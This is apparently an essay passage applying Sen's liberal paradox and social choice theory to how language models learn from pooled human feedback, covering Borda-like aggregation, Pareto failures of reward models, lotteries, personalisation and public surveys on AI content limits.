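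Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying under such a rule, assuming that each person's preferences add up across requests. They also prove that the rule is "unanimous". This doesn't contradict Sen's theorem, because their unanimity condition applies only when everyone has exactly the same preferences, which makes it much weaker than Pareto's.

Suppose P counts an explicit story for himself as a loss of 1 and one for L as a loss of 2, while L counts a story for herself as a gain of 1 and one for P as a gain of 2. If the rule gives each person the only vote on their own request, only L gets a story, which leaves P at −2 and L at +1. Both would be better off if only P got one, with P at −1 and L at +2. The rule protects both people's choices but violates the Pareto condition. *Aggregation* notes that separate votes on separate issues generally violate this condition.

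Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would fare with a model trained by the usual method. Some, though not all, would do worse than with a model that picked between answers at random, which is a serious failing. The estimate doesn't test Mishra's claim directly, because a person can do well overall and still dislike some of the answers. Still, evidence of this kind is more likely to settle the question than a theorem about what might happen on some profile of preferences.

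In Mishra's classroom example, a student may want a teaching assistant to avoid language she considers racist. If her classmates draw the line elsewhere and the assistant gives the whole class the same answers, it will disappoint somebody. The example supports a narrower conclusion because this conflict comes from ordinary disagreement about a shared answer and doesn't require any rights or unanimous preferences. Mishra's remedy, a family of models each aligned with a particular group, would help by letting the answers vary. But it would also let one group receive something that another group objects to, which is when Sen's conflict can arise.

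The theorem is more of a problem for a proposal by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit. As aashishreddy explains in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, they suggest an AI should follow society's preferences where people broadly agree and fall back on fundamental rights where they don't. With the two switches, the AI would follow P and L's shared preference for x over y and their rights on the other two pairs, which produces Sen's cycle. This may not matter for the agreements Korinek and Balwit have in mind, such as avoiding loss of life, because nobody has a right that conflicts with them.

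### Which objections give other people a claim?

*Aggregation* includes in its list of nosy preferences objections to bomb-making instructions, leaks of personal data, AI systems deceiving their users, and anyone seeing certain content. Sen's conflict requires a more specific kind of preference, one about a matter that another person is entitled to settle. L isn't entitled to decide alone whether she gets instructions for a working bomb. That choice is outside her personal sphere, so the assistant doesn't override her liberty by refusing.

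People object to what an AI gives somebody else for at least four reasons, and these don't all give the objector, or anyone else, a claim:

| Reason for objecting | Example | Who has a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | L asks how to build a bomb, or where a stranger lives | The people who could be harmed |
| Protection of the user | L asks about a dangerous dose of a drug | L herself |
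| Offence | P hates to think of L reading an explicit story | Nobody, if L reads it in private |
| Concern for shared culture | P fears what millions of such stories will do to people's expectations of sex | Perhaps everyone, but over general policy and not over L's story |

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the objection would still hold if P stopped minding. A bomb would be just as dangerous if P didn't care about it. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* draws the same distinction formally by recording people's interests separately from their preferences. It calls a new state a *liberal successor* of the present one if everyone in some group likes it at least as much, at least one of them likes it more, and the change lowers the welfare of nobody outside the group. Giving L her explicit story passes this test with L as the group, provided that P's displeasure isn't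 a loss of welfare, whereas giving her the bomb fails it.

Harm is usually a risk rather than a certainty, which makes the test harder to apply. L may ask about a bomb for a scene in a thriller, but the scene probably doesn't need the right quantities of each chemical. The strength of other people's claim depends on how likely and how serious the harm would be, and on how much the answer would add to what L could find elsewhere.

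With personal data, the claim belongs to the person the data is about. *Aggregation* uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its context. A fitness tracker may send your heart rate to your running coach but not to an advertising network. Likewise, a stranger who gives his address to a courier hasn't agreed to let L have it. P may disapprove of L's snooping, but the stranger's claim would be just as strong if P approved. It's harder to say what claim the stranger would have if L asked for an explicit story about him and never showed it to anyone.

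Deception is different because the user usually has the strongest complaint. If P doesn't want the assistant to lie to L, he wants what she is entitled to anyway. Their preferences conflict only if L wants the assistant to pretend, perhaps by playing a character who insists on being human. In that case she isn't deceived, because she has chosen the pretence.

*Aggregation* distinguishes paternalism, which overrides people's choices for their own sake, from nosy preferences, defined here as caring about others' choices for one's own sake, although it earlier lists paternalism as an example of a nosy preference. A refusal to explain how to make a drug may be paternalistic, nosy or both. The distinction doesn't affect Sen's theorem, because P's ranking can be the same whether he wants to protect L or can't stand the thought of her reading. But it does affect what the assistant should do. The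 chapter recommends that a user be able to insist on her original choice after a paternalistic refusal, but allowing this would be absurd if the refusal protects somebody else.

The chapter gives four conditions that might justify paternalism. The system may know something that the user doesn't, the user may be impaired, the choice may harm her future self, or the harm may be severe and irreversible. None of these obviously applies to an adult who wants an explicit story, but several may apply to somebody in despair who asks about an overdose. Even then, the reason to intervene is her own interest, and P's wish that she be safe, though admirable, does not strengthen it.

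P's offence gives him a claim over what he comes across himself. If he and L share an account, or L posts her story where he will see it, her reading is no longer entirely private. But if he is upset only by knowing that she reads such things, giving him a claim would let people control one another's reading by minding it enough.

Concern for shared culture is the hardest to classify. One more story makes no noticeable difference to anyone's expectations, so P's worry gives him no claim over L's story. But a few million stories might have a public effect, even if each is a private choice. If it harmed people's interests, that would be a reason to give everyone some say over the general policy. There would have to be evidence of the harm, because critics have made similar predictions about many things, including novels, and without evidence it is hard to tell this objection from offence on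 a larger scale.

### Overriding the user

*Whose?*, another chapter of the same textbook, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, discusses when an AI system should override its user. It calls assistance *liberal* if it follows each user's own preferences, and *illiberal* if it enforces community standards or overrides users to prevent harm. The chapter's main example is an assistant that helps researchers review conference submissions. If a reviewer tends to be harsh, a liberal assistant learns that style and helps the reviewer write in it, while an illiberal one nudges the reviewer towards constructive criticism.

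According to the chapter, "Sen's framework" suggests that illiberal assistance may be justified in three situations:

- The user's preferences harm third parties, as harsh reviews harm authors.
- The user formed the preferences under poor conditions, for example while tired.
- Many people's separate choices add up to collective harm, as when so many reviews are harsh that authors leave the field.

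These conditions are reasonable, but Sen didn't propose them in his 1970 paper, which contains no test for overriding anybody. He later proposed resolving the paradox by weakening the Pareto condition and keeping the protected choices.

The conditions also have little in common. Harm to third parties limits what falls within the personal sphere. A review goes to the authors and affects whether their paper is accepted, so its tone isn't the reviewer's own business in the way that L's reading is hers. The same is true of any answer that a user passes on. A cruel story about P may be L's own affair while it stays on her screen, but it may be harassment once she sends it to him.

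If the reviewer is tired, an assistant that softens her draft may be doing what she would want after a night's sleep. On Sen's account of indirect liberty, that could count as respecting her choice, much as relatives respect a dead man's wishes about his funeral. But unlike the relatives, the assistant could also ask her in the morning. Collective harm raises the same difficulty as the concern for shared culture, because no single review drives anyone out of a field.

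*Whose?* recommends liberal assistance as the default, with exceptions that the system explains and users can appeal. The default covers entertainment and creative work, and the exceptions cover healthcare, criminal justice and severe harm to third parties. L's story is both entertainment and creative work, so she would get it. Both liberal and illiberal assistance can be unfair. In the chapter's simulation, the liberal assistant makes biased reviewers harsher, and the illiberal one pulls all reviewers, even those who were already fair, towards a single standard. If a dominant group set that standard, other people's ways of reviewing may disappear.

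### People who decide because they know more

A group may also let a person settle a question because they know more about it. Dietrich and List (2008), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, showed that this can lead to the same kind of conflict. In their example, half the members of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above some threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. The emissions experts think that emissions are above the threshold, but that this won't cause warming. The warming experts think that emissions above the threshold would cause warming, but that emissions are below it. Nobody on the committee expects warming. Yet if the committee defers to each group on its own subject, it must accept that emissions are above the threshold and that this causes warming, and so it must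 predict warming.

A developer could run into this when deciding whether an assistant should answer a question about a toxic gas. Suppose chemists decide whether the answer contains anything that isn't in an ordinary library, and security specialists decide whether the assistant should refuse if it does. The chemists think the answer does contain such information, but that the assistant should give it anyway. The security specialists think the assistant should refuse to give such information, but that everything in this answer is in every library. Both groups want the assistant to answer, but following each group on its own subject leads to a refusal.

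Dietrich and List proved that the conflict is general. Suppose two people are each decisive over one statement, and everyone accepts some other statements under discussion that are compatible with either person's view but not with both together. The group then has to accept all of these, and contradicts itself. In the committee, the other statement is that there won't be any warming. Sen's theorem is the special case in which the statements have the form "x is better than y". Herzberg (2014), in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?*, extended the result to rules that combine people's probabilities, so asking the experts how confident they are wouldn't solve the problem.

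The result also holds when groups are decisive instead of individuals, even if a group decides only when all its members agree. This matters for an assistant with a million users, because a policy on explicit fiction affects everyone who asks for it, not just L. The conflict remains even if all of those people together have the right to receive it and everyone else has the right not to.

Dietrich and List also give a version of the book example in which each person has a copy. L wants both of them to read it. P wants neither of them to read it, but if L does, he wants to read it too, so that he knows what she has been exposed to. So they agree that if L reads the book, P should too. If each decides about their own reading, L reads it and P doesn't. Users of an assistant might likewise agree that P should be able to see whatever L sees, but P might still not want to look.

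The conflict disappears if even one party defers to the others on their subjects. If the security specialists accepted the chemists' judgement that the information is new, they would have to conclude that the assistant should refuse, and the parties would no longer unanimously favour answering. Asking experts to defer in this way is reasonable, since anyone who thinks the chemists know best has a reason to believe them. P has no comparable reason to start wanting L to read explicit stories.

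Dietrich and List point out that the two kinds of right also call for different arguments. For liberal rights, whether they should override unanimity depends on how much we value liberty. For expert rights over factual questions, it depends on which method is more likely to get the facts right. If the committee's experts are right about their own subjects, there will be warming even though nobody expects it, and the committee should overrule its unanimous view. If they know no more than their colleagues, there is little reason to let them decide. Whether an assistant should refuse a question is only partly factual, so the chemists and security specialists can't settle it by expertise alone.

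L's claim to choose her own reading doesn't depend on her being a good judge of fiction. But when a doctor compares a chatbot's medical answers for a developer, other people will receive those answers, and her judgement should count because she is likely to be right. If she is wrong, the developer can overrule her without taking away a decision that was hers to make.

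## What happens to personal choices when a model learns from pooled feedback?

With *pooled feedback*, the developer merges judgements from many people into one training signal for one shared model. A doctor's verdict on a medical answer and P's opinion of L's explicit story usually go into the same set of comparisons. The reward model learns which answer each annotator preferred, but not whose business the answer was. Under *per-user control*, by contrast, each user sets what the system shows them.

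### Training as an election

When developers pool feedback from people who disagree, the usual training method settles the disagreements in a way that closely resembles the *Borda count*, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the alternatives, and an alternative gets one point from a voter for every alternative that the voter ranks below it. With three alternatives, a first place is worth two points, a second place one, and a last place zero.

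The link runs through the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward learning assumes. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that an annotator will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer then fits these scores to the annotators' choices. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, at the best fit each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must put the answers in the order of

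Borda(a) = the average, over all opponents b, of the share of annotators who prefer a to b.

This is the Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for annotators who want different things. They assumed unlimited data, pairs of answers picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

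Direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model, leads to the same ordering, except that each answer is compared with answers the starting model tends to write. Training preserves only the order of the Borda scores and doesn't raise each answer's probability in proportion to its score, contrary to the description in *Aggregation*. In the ideal case, it multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where β is larger the further the developer lets the model drift from its starting point.

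Annotators normally compare texts, not outcomes such as x, y and z. To apply the result to P and L, suppose the developer asks them to compare settings of the two account switches, and they rank the settings as they ranked the outcomes for the book. The middle column below uses their full rankings. The last column counts only each person's preferences about their own reading, and tied alternatives share the points.

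| Setting | Points from full rankings (P + L) | Points from own reading only (P + L) |
|---|---|---|
| x: only P gets explicit stories | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + ½ = ½ |
| y: only L gets them | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1½ + 2 = 3½ |
| z: nobody gets them | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1½ + ½ = 2 |

Pooled feedback ranks x first, so P gets stories he doesn't want and L, who wants them, gets none. It ranks y, the outcome that per-user control would produce, last. If each person's judgement counts only for that person's own stories, y wins easily, even though P and L both prefer x.

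The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the full rankings are about 0.76 for x, 0 for z and −0.76 for y. If the starting model picked each setting a third of the time, training with β = 1 would raise x's share to 59%, and β = 5 would raise it to 98%. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can magnify small aggregation errors in this way.

They also describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. In that sense x is a good compromise, since it is L's first choice and P's second. That would sensibly settle a dispute about a shared room, but here it decides what two people read on their own screens.

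Adding annotators wouldn't make y win. If a hundred people vote on the two switches, each with either P's ranking or L's, y loses whatever the mix, because everyone prefers x to it. x wins unless more than two thirds of the voters have P's ranking, in which case z wins.

### How the choice of questions changes the winner

*Aggregation* warns that the link to Borda can fail if the developer shows annotators some kinds of answer more often than others, or gives different pairs to different annotators. Suppose, in the example of the two switches, that the developer wants to respect each person's sphere, and so asks only P to compare x with z and only L to compare y with z. Both still compare x with y. P picks z over x, L picks y over z, and both pick x over y, so the training data now contain Sen's cycle. If the three questions are equally common, the best fit gives all three settings the same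 score, and the model learns nothing from training. If the developer asks about x and y more often than about the other pairs, x comes first. If it asks about them less often, y comes first. The sampling therefore determines whether L gets her stories, though the developer may not have considered its effect on liberty.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, which Halpern and colleagues call a lack of robustness to clones. Suppose 70 of the hundred annotators rank the settings as P does and 30 as L does. Then z wins, with an average win rate of 70% against 65% for x. If the developer then splits y into two settings that differ only in the typeface of L's stories, a difference nobody cares about, x gains a second opponent that it beats unanimously. Its average win rate rises to 77% while that of z stays at 70%, so x wins and P gets explicit stories only because y was split. A known remedy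 gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

*Aggregation* also lists violations of the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions among the reasons for failure, which seems too pessimistic. No set of scores can reproduce P and L's choices, since x always beats y but only ties with z, and z only ties with y. The best-fitting scores still follow the Borda order, because the proof requires balanced comparisons but doesn't require people to behave as the model assumes. If people did behave that way, the choice of pairs would hardly matter, since any adequate sample would recover the same scores.

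### Whose answer was it?

No method of pooling can protect personal choices if it ignores who gave which judgement. Suppose such a method made L decisive over y and z. Since it treats P's and L's rankings alike, it would also have to make P decisive over y and z, and it couldn't follow both when they disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's judgements but is not available to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they find useful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most students slightly but badly hurts those who need the money.

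Nobody in this example is nosy. A wealthy student who skips the paragraph about grants is choosing only what she reads herself, and may be happy for others to read it. Pooling turns her private preference into a vote on what everybody reads. The same happens when annotators compare an explicit story with a refusal and the data don't specify a reader. P chooses the refusal and L chooses the story, so a third annotator breaks the tie and decides what both of them get.

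Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy by training reward models that estimate a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On data that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the spread showed where the two conflicted. It could also show that people disagree about explicit fiction, but a wide spread looks the same whether they disagree about a public notice or about L's bedtime reading.

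### Ranking an answer below one that everybody likes less

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since an alternative that everyone prefers to another gets more points. But this guarantee assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so raising one answer's score changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found that this can violate the Pareto condition.

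They studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, and they assumed that every annotator's own preferences have this form too. They proved that the Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar ones can rank an answer below another that every annotator likes less. Here is a small version of their counterexample, with four stories and two features:

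| Story | Explicitness | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | a tiny step below C | half a tiny step above C |

Two thirds of the annotators like explicitness but care three times as much about the writing. The other third care only about explicitness and prefer less of it. Everyone prefers D to C, the majority because it is better written and the minority because it is tamer. The two groups disagree about every other pair. The weights that best fit all the comparisons are about 0.36 for explicitness and 0.17 for writing. With these weights, D scores below C because being tamer lowers its score more than being better written raises it.

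Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with the idea of a limited budget. When annotators disagree, a large gap between two scores fits one side well and the other very badly, so disagreement keeps all the scores fairly close together. Comparisons that are common or involve very different answers have the most influence over how the fit uses this budget. C and D are so alike that the unanimous preference between them has almost no influence.

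The failure can still occur with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. They tailor the counterexamples to the size of the model, so we can't infer from the proofs how often the far larger networks in commercial use fail this way. For linear rewards, they restored the Pareto condition by changing the data so that the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the two answers in every pair are the same distance apart. Real datasets are unlikely to meet these conditions, and even if they did, the reward could still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

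Ge and colleagues instead proposed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the answer that wins the most majority contests among those that a linear reward can place there, and no answer is ranked above one that everybody prefers to it. They also showed that every linear rule that uses only the majority's preference between each pair of answers violates the Pareto condition for some groups of annotators.

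Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but report that the theorem holds once the value is corrected. They asked how far scores must depart from a linear formula to respect unanimous and majority preferences, and used the answer to train a linear reward. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this reward contradicted such preferences 16.12% less often than the usual method, so most of the violations remained.

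None of this avoids Sen's theorem. A rule that protects P's and L's choices must override a unanimous preference on some profiles. A linear reward model can also override a unanimous preference, but without protecting anyone's choices.

### Choosing by lottery

Another proposal, made by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, replaces the single score with a voting rule that picks answers at random with carefully chosen probabilities. The margin of answer a over answer b is the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities whose average margin against any other set is zero or higher. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. If majorities run in a cycle, the lottery can divide the probability among the answers in the cycle.

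*Nash learning from human feedback* can approximate such a lottery. It treats training as a game between two versions of the model, won by the one whose answer people prefer, and looks for a version that no other version can beat on average.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to answer a question about its favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population in which two people in five ranked the colours red, green, blue and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. For every five people, red gets seven Borda points, blue six and green two. Standard training produced red almost every time, though most people preferred blue. When the researchers removed green, standard training produced blue instead. The lottery method produced blue in both cases, and with cyclic preferences it produced each colour about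 a third of the time.

This is a clear improvement if the group needs one colour. But if the colour is for each person's own bedroom, the two who like red now have blue walls, which was Sen's complaint about majority rule.

With P's and L's rankings, x beats y by two votes to none, and the other two pairs are tied. The maximal lotteries are x for certain, z for certain, and any mixture of the two, so y has no chance of being chosen. Adding a voter who shares P's ranking makes z certain, and adding one who shares L's ranking instead makes x certain.

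Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, describes maximal lotteries as the only random rule that satisfies the conditions of Arrow's theorem, suitably restated. This doesn't help with Sen's theorem, which relies on fewer conditions. Whether Sen's result survives in a random setting depends on how one translates his demands:

- *Bans.* Sen's conditions could rule out the same alternatives for a lottery as for an ordinary choice. They exclude x, y and z, but the three probabilities must add up to one, so the impossibility returns unchanged.
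- *Better odds.* One could require only that the preferred alternative in each pair be more likely than the other. Then z must be likelier than x, x likelier than y, and y likelier than z, which is also impossible.
- *Odds at least as good.* If equal chances are enough, giving each alternative a third meets all the demands.

The last version is consistent, but it doesn't respect P's and L's liberty, because it leaves to chance what each has a right to decide. P gets explicit stories a third of the time despite his right to refuse them, and L goes without them two thirds of the time despite her right to have them. Both would also prefer a lottery that added y's probability to x's.

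### Unanimity among a million users

So far, only two people have had to agree for a preference to be unanimous. If ten people chose between two answers by flipping coins, all ten would favour a given answer about once in 1,024 cases. With twenty people, it would be about once in a million. Real people agree more often than coin flips would, because they share tastes and most prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. But even if each of a thousand people independently had a 99% chance of preferring the same answer, all of them would prefer it only about once in 23,000 cases.

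Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the Pareto condition is more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, than when they are a large group of annotators. Three principles may well agree, but they have no private choices to protect, such as what to read, so Sen's conflict between liberty and unanimity doesn't obviously apply to them.

Among a million users, somebody would nearly always disagree, so a service that gave each user control over their own stories would rarely go against a preference they all shared. Sen's theorem therefore looks less important at scale, but this is partly because his Pareto condition applies only when everyone prefers x to y. Most users have never heard of P and L and don't care which of them gets a story, and a single indifferent user stops the condition from applying. A slightly stronger version requires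 the collective to follow any preference that somebody has and nobody opposes. Under that version, indifferent users have no effect, and the conflict between P and L returns. Someone who likes the Pareto condition because it respects people's wishes should probably accept the stronger version too, since it is odd for P and L's wishes to lose their force because a stranger has no opinion.

More often, L's choice conflicts with what most people would choose. Pooled feedback gives her judgement about her own stories the same weight as anyone else's, so with a million annotators it counts for one millionth of the total. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training and discard the size of the majority as noise. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer a refusal to an explicit story and 30 prefer the story, the data then record only that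 the refusal won. The 30 might otherwise have made the model a little more willing to write such stories, but they have no effect on that comparison.

The loss to L requires only a shared model and a taste that most annotators don't share. It can happen without nosy preferences, a cycle, or anyone wishing to control her reading. The loss doesn't follow from the theorem, but it resembles the problem Sen originally raised with majority rule, and at this scale it is likely to affect many more people than the cycle does.

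### Is personalisation better for everyone?

If pooling causes the trouble, the natural remedy is to learn each person's preferences separately. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She calls personalisation "a genuine Pareto improvement", saying that people with minority tastes get much better answers and nobody else gets worse ones.

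Her examples support the claim. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A shared model that follows the majority gives everyone direct answers. If the developer personalises the model, the 40% get their caveats and the 60% still get direct answers. Nobody minds how many caveats a stranger reads, so nobody is worse off, apart from any added expense or loss of privacy. The same holds for technical depth, formality and the paragraph about the Pell Grant.

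The claim fails when people care what others receive. Recall the version of the book example in which both can have a copy. From best to worst, P's ranking is "nobody, only P, only L, both", and L's is "both, only P, only L, nobody". If a shared model has been treating them alike and then starts to follow each user's own wishes, only L gets explicit stories:

| Shared model before the change | Effect on P | Effect on L |
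|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets explicit stories | Worse: from first choice to third | Better: from last choice to third |
| Both get explicit stories | Better: from last choice to third | Worse: from first choice to third |

Personalisation makes one of them worse off from either starting point, so it is not a Pareto improvement here. L loses in the second case because she enjoyed P's having to read the stories. Her preference, like P's objection, is about what the other person reads. Both would also rather have "only P" than the personalised result, so that result violates the Pareto condition.

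Gârbacea cites results from LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models, on which such models do 15–30% better than ones that treat everyone alike. This is good evidence that personalisation can give people answers that suit them better, but the benchmark measures how well L's answers suit L, not whether P objects to them.

One could defend the claim by not counting P's displeasure, as Mill would probably have done. Personalisation would then make L better off and leave P's position unchanged. This may well be the right view of L's stories, but it requires a moral judgement about which losses count. Gârbacea makes such judgements too, since she wants personalisation to operate within universal safety constraints, which would deny some users the answers that suit them best.

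## How far do people care what an AI says to others?

Personalisation can leave P worse off only if he minds what L reads. Surveys and experiments can measure how many real users are like him, and the evidence so far suggests that many people do care what an AI tells strangers. But Sen's conflict arises only if P and L are both meddlesome in Blau's sense, each caring more about what the other reads than about their own reading.

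### What would count as evidence

Researchers who wanted to find Sen's profile among real people would need only two answers from each person:

| Question | P's answer | L's answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the other person goes without the story, do you want it? | No | Yes |
| If exactly one of you has to get it, who should it be? | Me | The other person |

P's answers put z above x and x above y, so he must also rank z above y. His objection to L's reading follows from these two answers, so nobody has to ask him about it. L's answers give the ranking x, y, z in the same way.

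The more obvious survey question, whether the AI should write such stories for other people, isn't enough to identify rankings that contribute to a cycle. If P wants neither himself nor L to have the story, his ranking could be z, x, y, which contributes to a cycle, or z, y, x, his ranking when the chatbot example first came up, which didn't. Both rankings are nosy, and they differ only in whether P would rather have the story himself or let L have it if one of them had to.

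A survey of people like P would also cover only half of the conflict. Even if nearly everyone objected to strangers getting explicit stories, there would be no cycle unless some of the people who want the stories would rather a reluctant reader got them instead.

Suppose 10% of users give P's two answers and 5% give L's. The chance that two randomly chosen users include one of each type is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1%. If each type made up a sixth of users, the same formula would give the 1 in 18 from the earlier count.

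Dougherty and Edward computed the probability of Sen's conflict and found that it rises with the number of people and with the number of protected pairs, even though more people then have to share the unanimous preference. In the earlier count, a third person made cycles rarer, but that person had no protected choice. Dougherty and Edward suggest that the preferences behind the paradox may be probable in democracies. But they computed this from the preferences people could have, and the 10% and the 5% can only come from real people.

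P may be willing to read the story himself, rather than let L read it, because he thinks it would corrupt her but do him no harm. Communication researchers call the belief that media affect other people more than oneself the *third-person effect*. L's ranking seems harder to explain for explicit fiction, unless she enjoys teasing P. It is easier to imagine for political arguments, which people often think the other side needs to hear more than they do.

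Cases like the dental guide, where both people can receive the same thing, would need a separate question about whether each person would read it if the other would then read it too.

Ideally, the answers would have consequences. P can easily tell a researcher that he would read the story to spare L, but he might hesitate if the story then appeared on his screen.

### What people ask of an AI service

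Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four criteria were to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The averages were:

| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
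| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

The high scores for measures against harmful content show that people want limits, but they don't show whom people want to protect. Somebody choosing a service may want to avoid harmful content themselves, keep it from their children, or stop a stranger from building a bomb. The criterion also combines dangerous and illegal content, so it is hard to tell what respondents would think of a lawful story that L reads alone. Encouraging positive values, the criterion most clearly about society as a whole, got the lowest score in both countries.

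Women rated measures against harmful content about half a point higher than men did, after allowing for age, politics and other characteristics. Respondents who used AI more also rated them higher, as did those who supported free speech more strongly, though this last link was weak. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch contrast it with earlier research on social media, which often found that people concerned about free speech resist moderation. They suggest that the public may not regard an AI's output as equivalent to human speech. If so, L can't count on supporters of free speech to defend her story, although they might still object to a rule against fiction that harms nobody.

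Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also cite research on online platforms, including 2023 work by Kozyreva and colleagues, as evidence that the public generally supports moderating harmful content. This support is ambiguous in the same way. A platform removes a post for everybody, so a person who wants it gone may be protecting their own feed, other people, or both. Offering people a choice between a personal filter and a ban for everyone could separate these motives. Someone who trusts the filter to work but still picks the ban presumably cares what other people see. Unlike P, though, that person might not be willing to see the post in order to keep it from others.

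An open question gives people more room to say whom they have in mind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine "instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to describe in two to five sentences what it should and shouldn't do.

Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, by far the most common request. About a fifth (21%) wanted the AI to keep people safe. This included protecting users from harm, such as encouragement to self-harm, and preventing them from harming others with the AI's help. Only 162 people (11%) mentioned guardrails, the restrictions developers build in to stop a model from producing certain content. Of these people, 106 wanted guardrails, 38 opposed them, and 18 had mixed feelings.

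The other 89% may have had views about guardrails too, since people wrote about 40 words on average and probably mentioned whatever came to mind first. The counts are also approximate, because deciding which values an answer expresses takes judgement. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, the two coders' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of the people with mixed feelings complained that an AI had wrongly flagged their fiction. Another said an AI had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Like L, these people wanted something for themselves, but nothing in their complaints suggests they would give it up so that a reluctant stranger would get it instead. Many of those with mixed feelings wanted users to be able to override guardrails after a warning, which would let L have her story without sending one to P.

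Other respondents added exceptions to their rules, for example that an AI shouldn't use abusive language unless the user expressly asks for it. Such a rule looks like the opposite of a nosy preference, because it sets a default that each user can change. Similarly, 18% objected to an AI that tries to influence its users' opinions, partly because they wanted to leave decisions to the human. They cared how the AI treats everybody, but they wanted other people to be free to make up their own minds.

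Some respondents distinguished what users want from the "greater good", but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention this only in passing. The survey's wording made the distinction hard to draw, because it asked for principles the AI would follow whatever the task. A person who wrote that an AI should never produce sexual content might have meant their own assistant or everyone's.

### Ranking answers for oneself and for the world

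OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank answers to questions on which reasonable people might disagree. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 questions, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers first by their own values and preferences, then by what would be best for the world overall, and explained both rankings. The published data contain 18,384 pairs of rankings.

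OpenAI compared participants' preferences among answers with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the document, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The comparison measures how far the public differs from the company, not how far people differ about what others may see. OpenAI cautions that participants judged such matters in isolation, for instance without weighing erotica against children's safety.

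In the published data, 14 participants ranked four answers to one of the questions, whether people should stop eating beef. Eight gave the same ranking for themselves and for the world, four changed it only by making or breaking a tie, and two reversed the order of at least one pair. One of those two ranked an answer defending beef as part of people's cultural heritage first for themselves and last for the world. So some people want an AI to tell the world something different from what they want to hear themselves, though we can't tell from one question how common this is.

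The gap between a person's two rankings picks out people who want one thing for themselves and another for everyone else, such as somebody who enjoys explicit stories but thinks the world would be better without them. It is a poor measure of how nosy people are, because P and L would show no gap. If P had to rank a refusal against an explicit story, he would put the refusal first for himself, because he doesn't want the story, and first for the world, because he doesn't want anyone else to have it either. L would put the story first both times.

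Matching rankings don't show that somebody is nosy either. A person who thinks everyone should choose for themselves might rank the refusal first for the world only because they assume most people share their taste. To distinguish this person from P, one would have to specify that the answer goes to L and that L wants the story.

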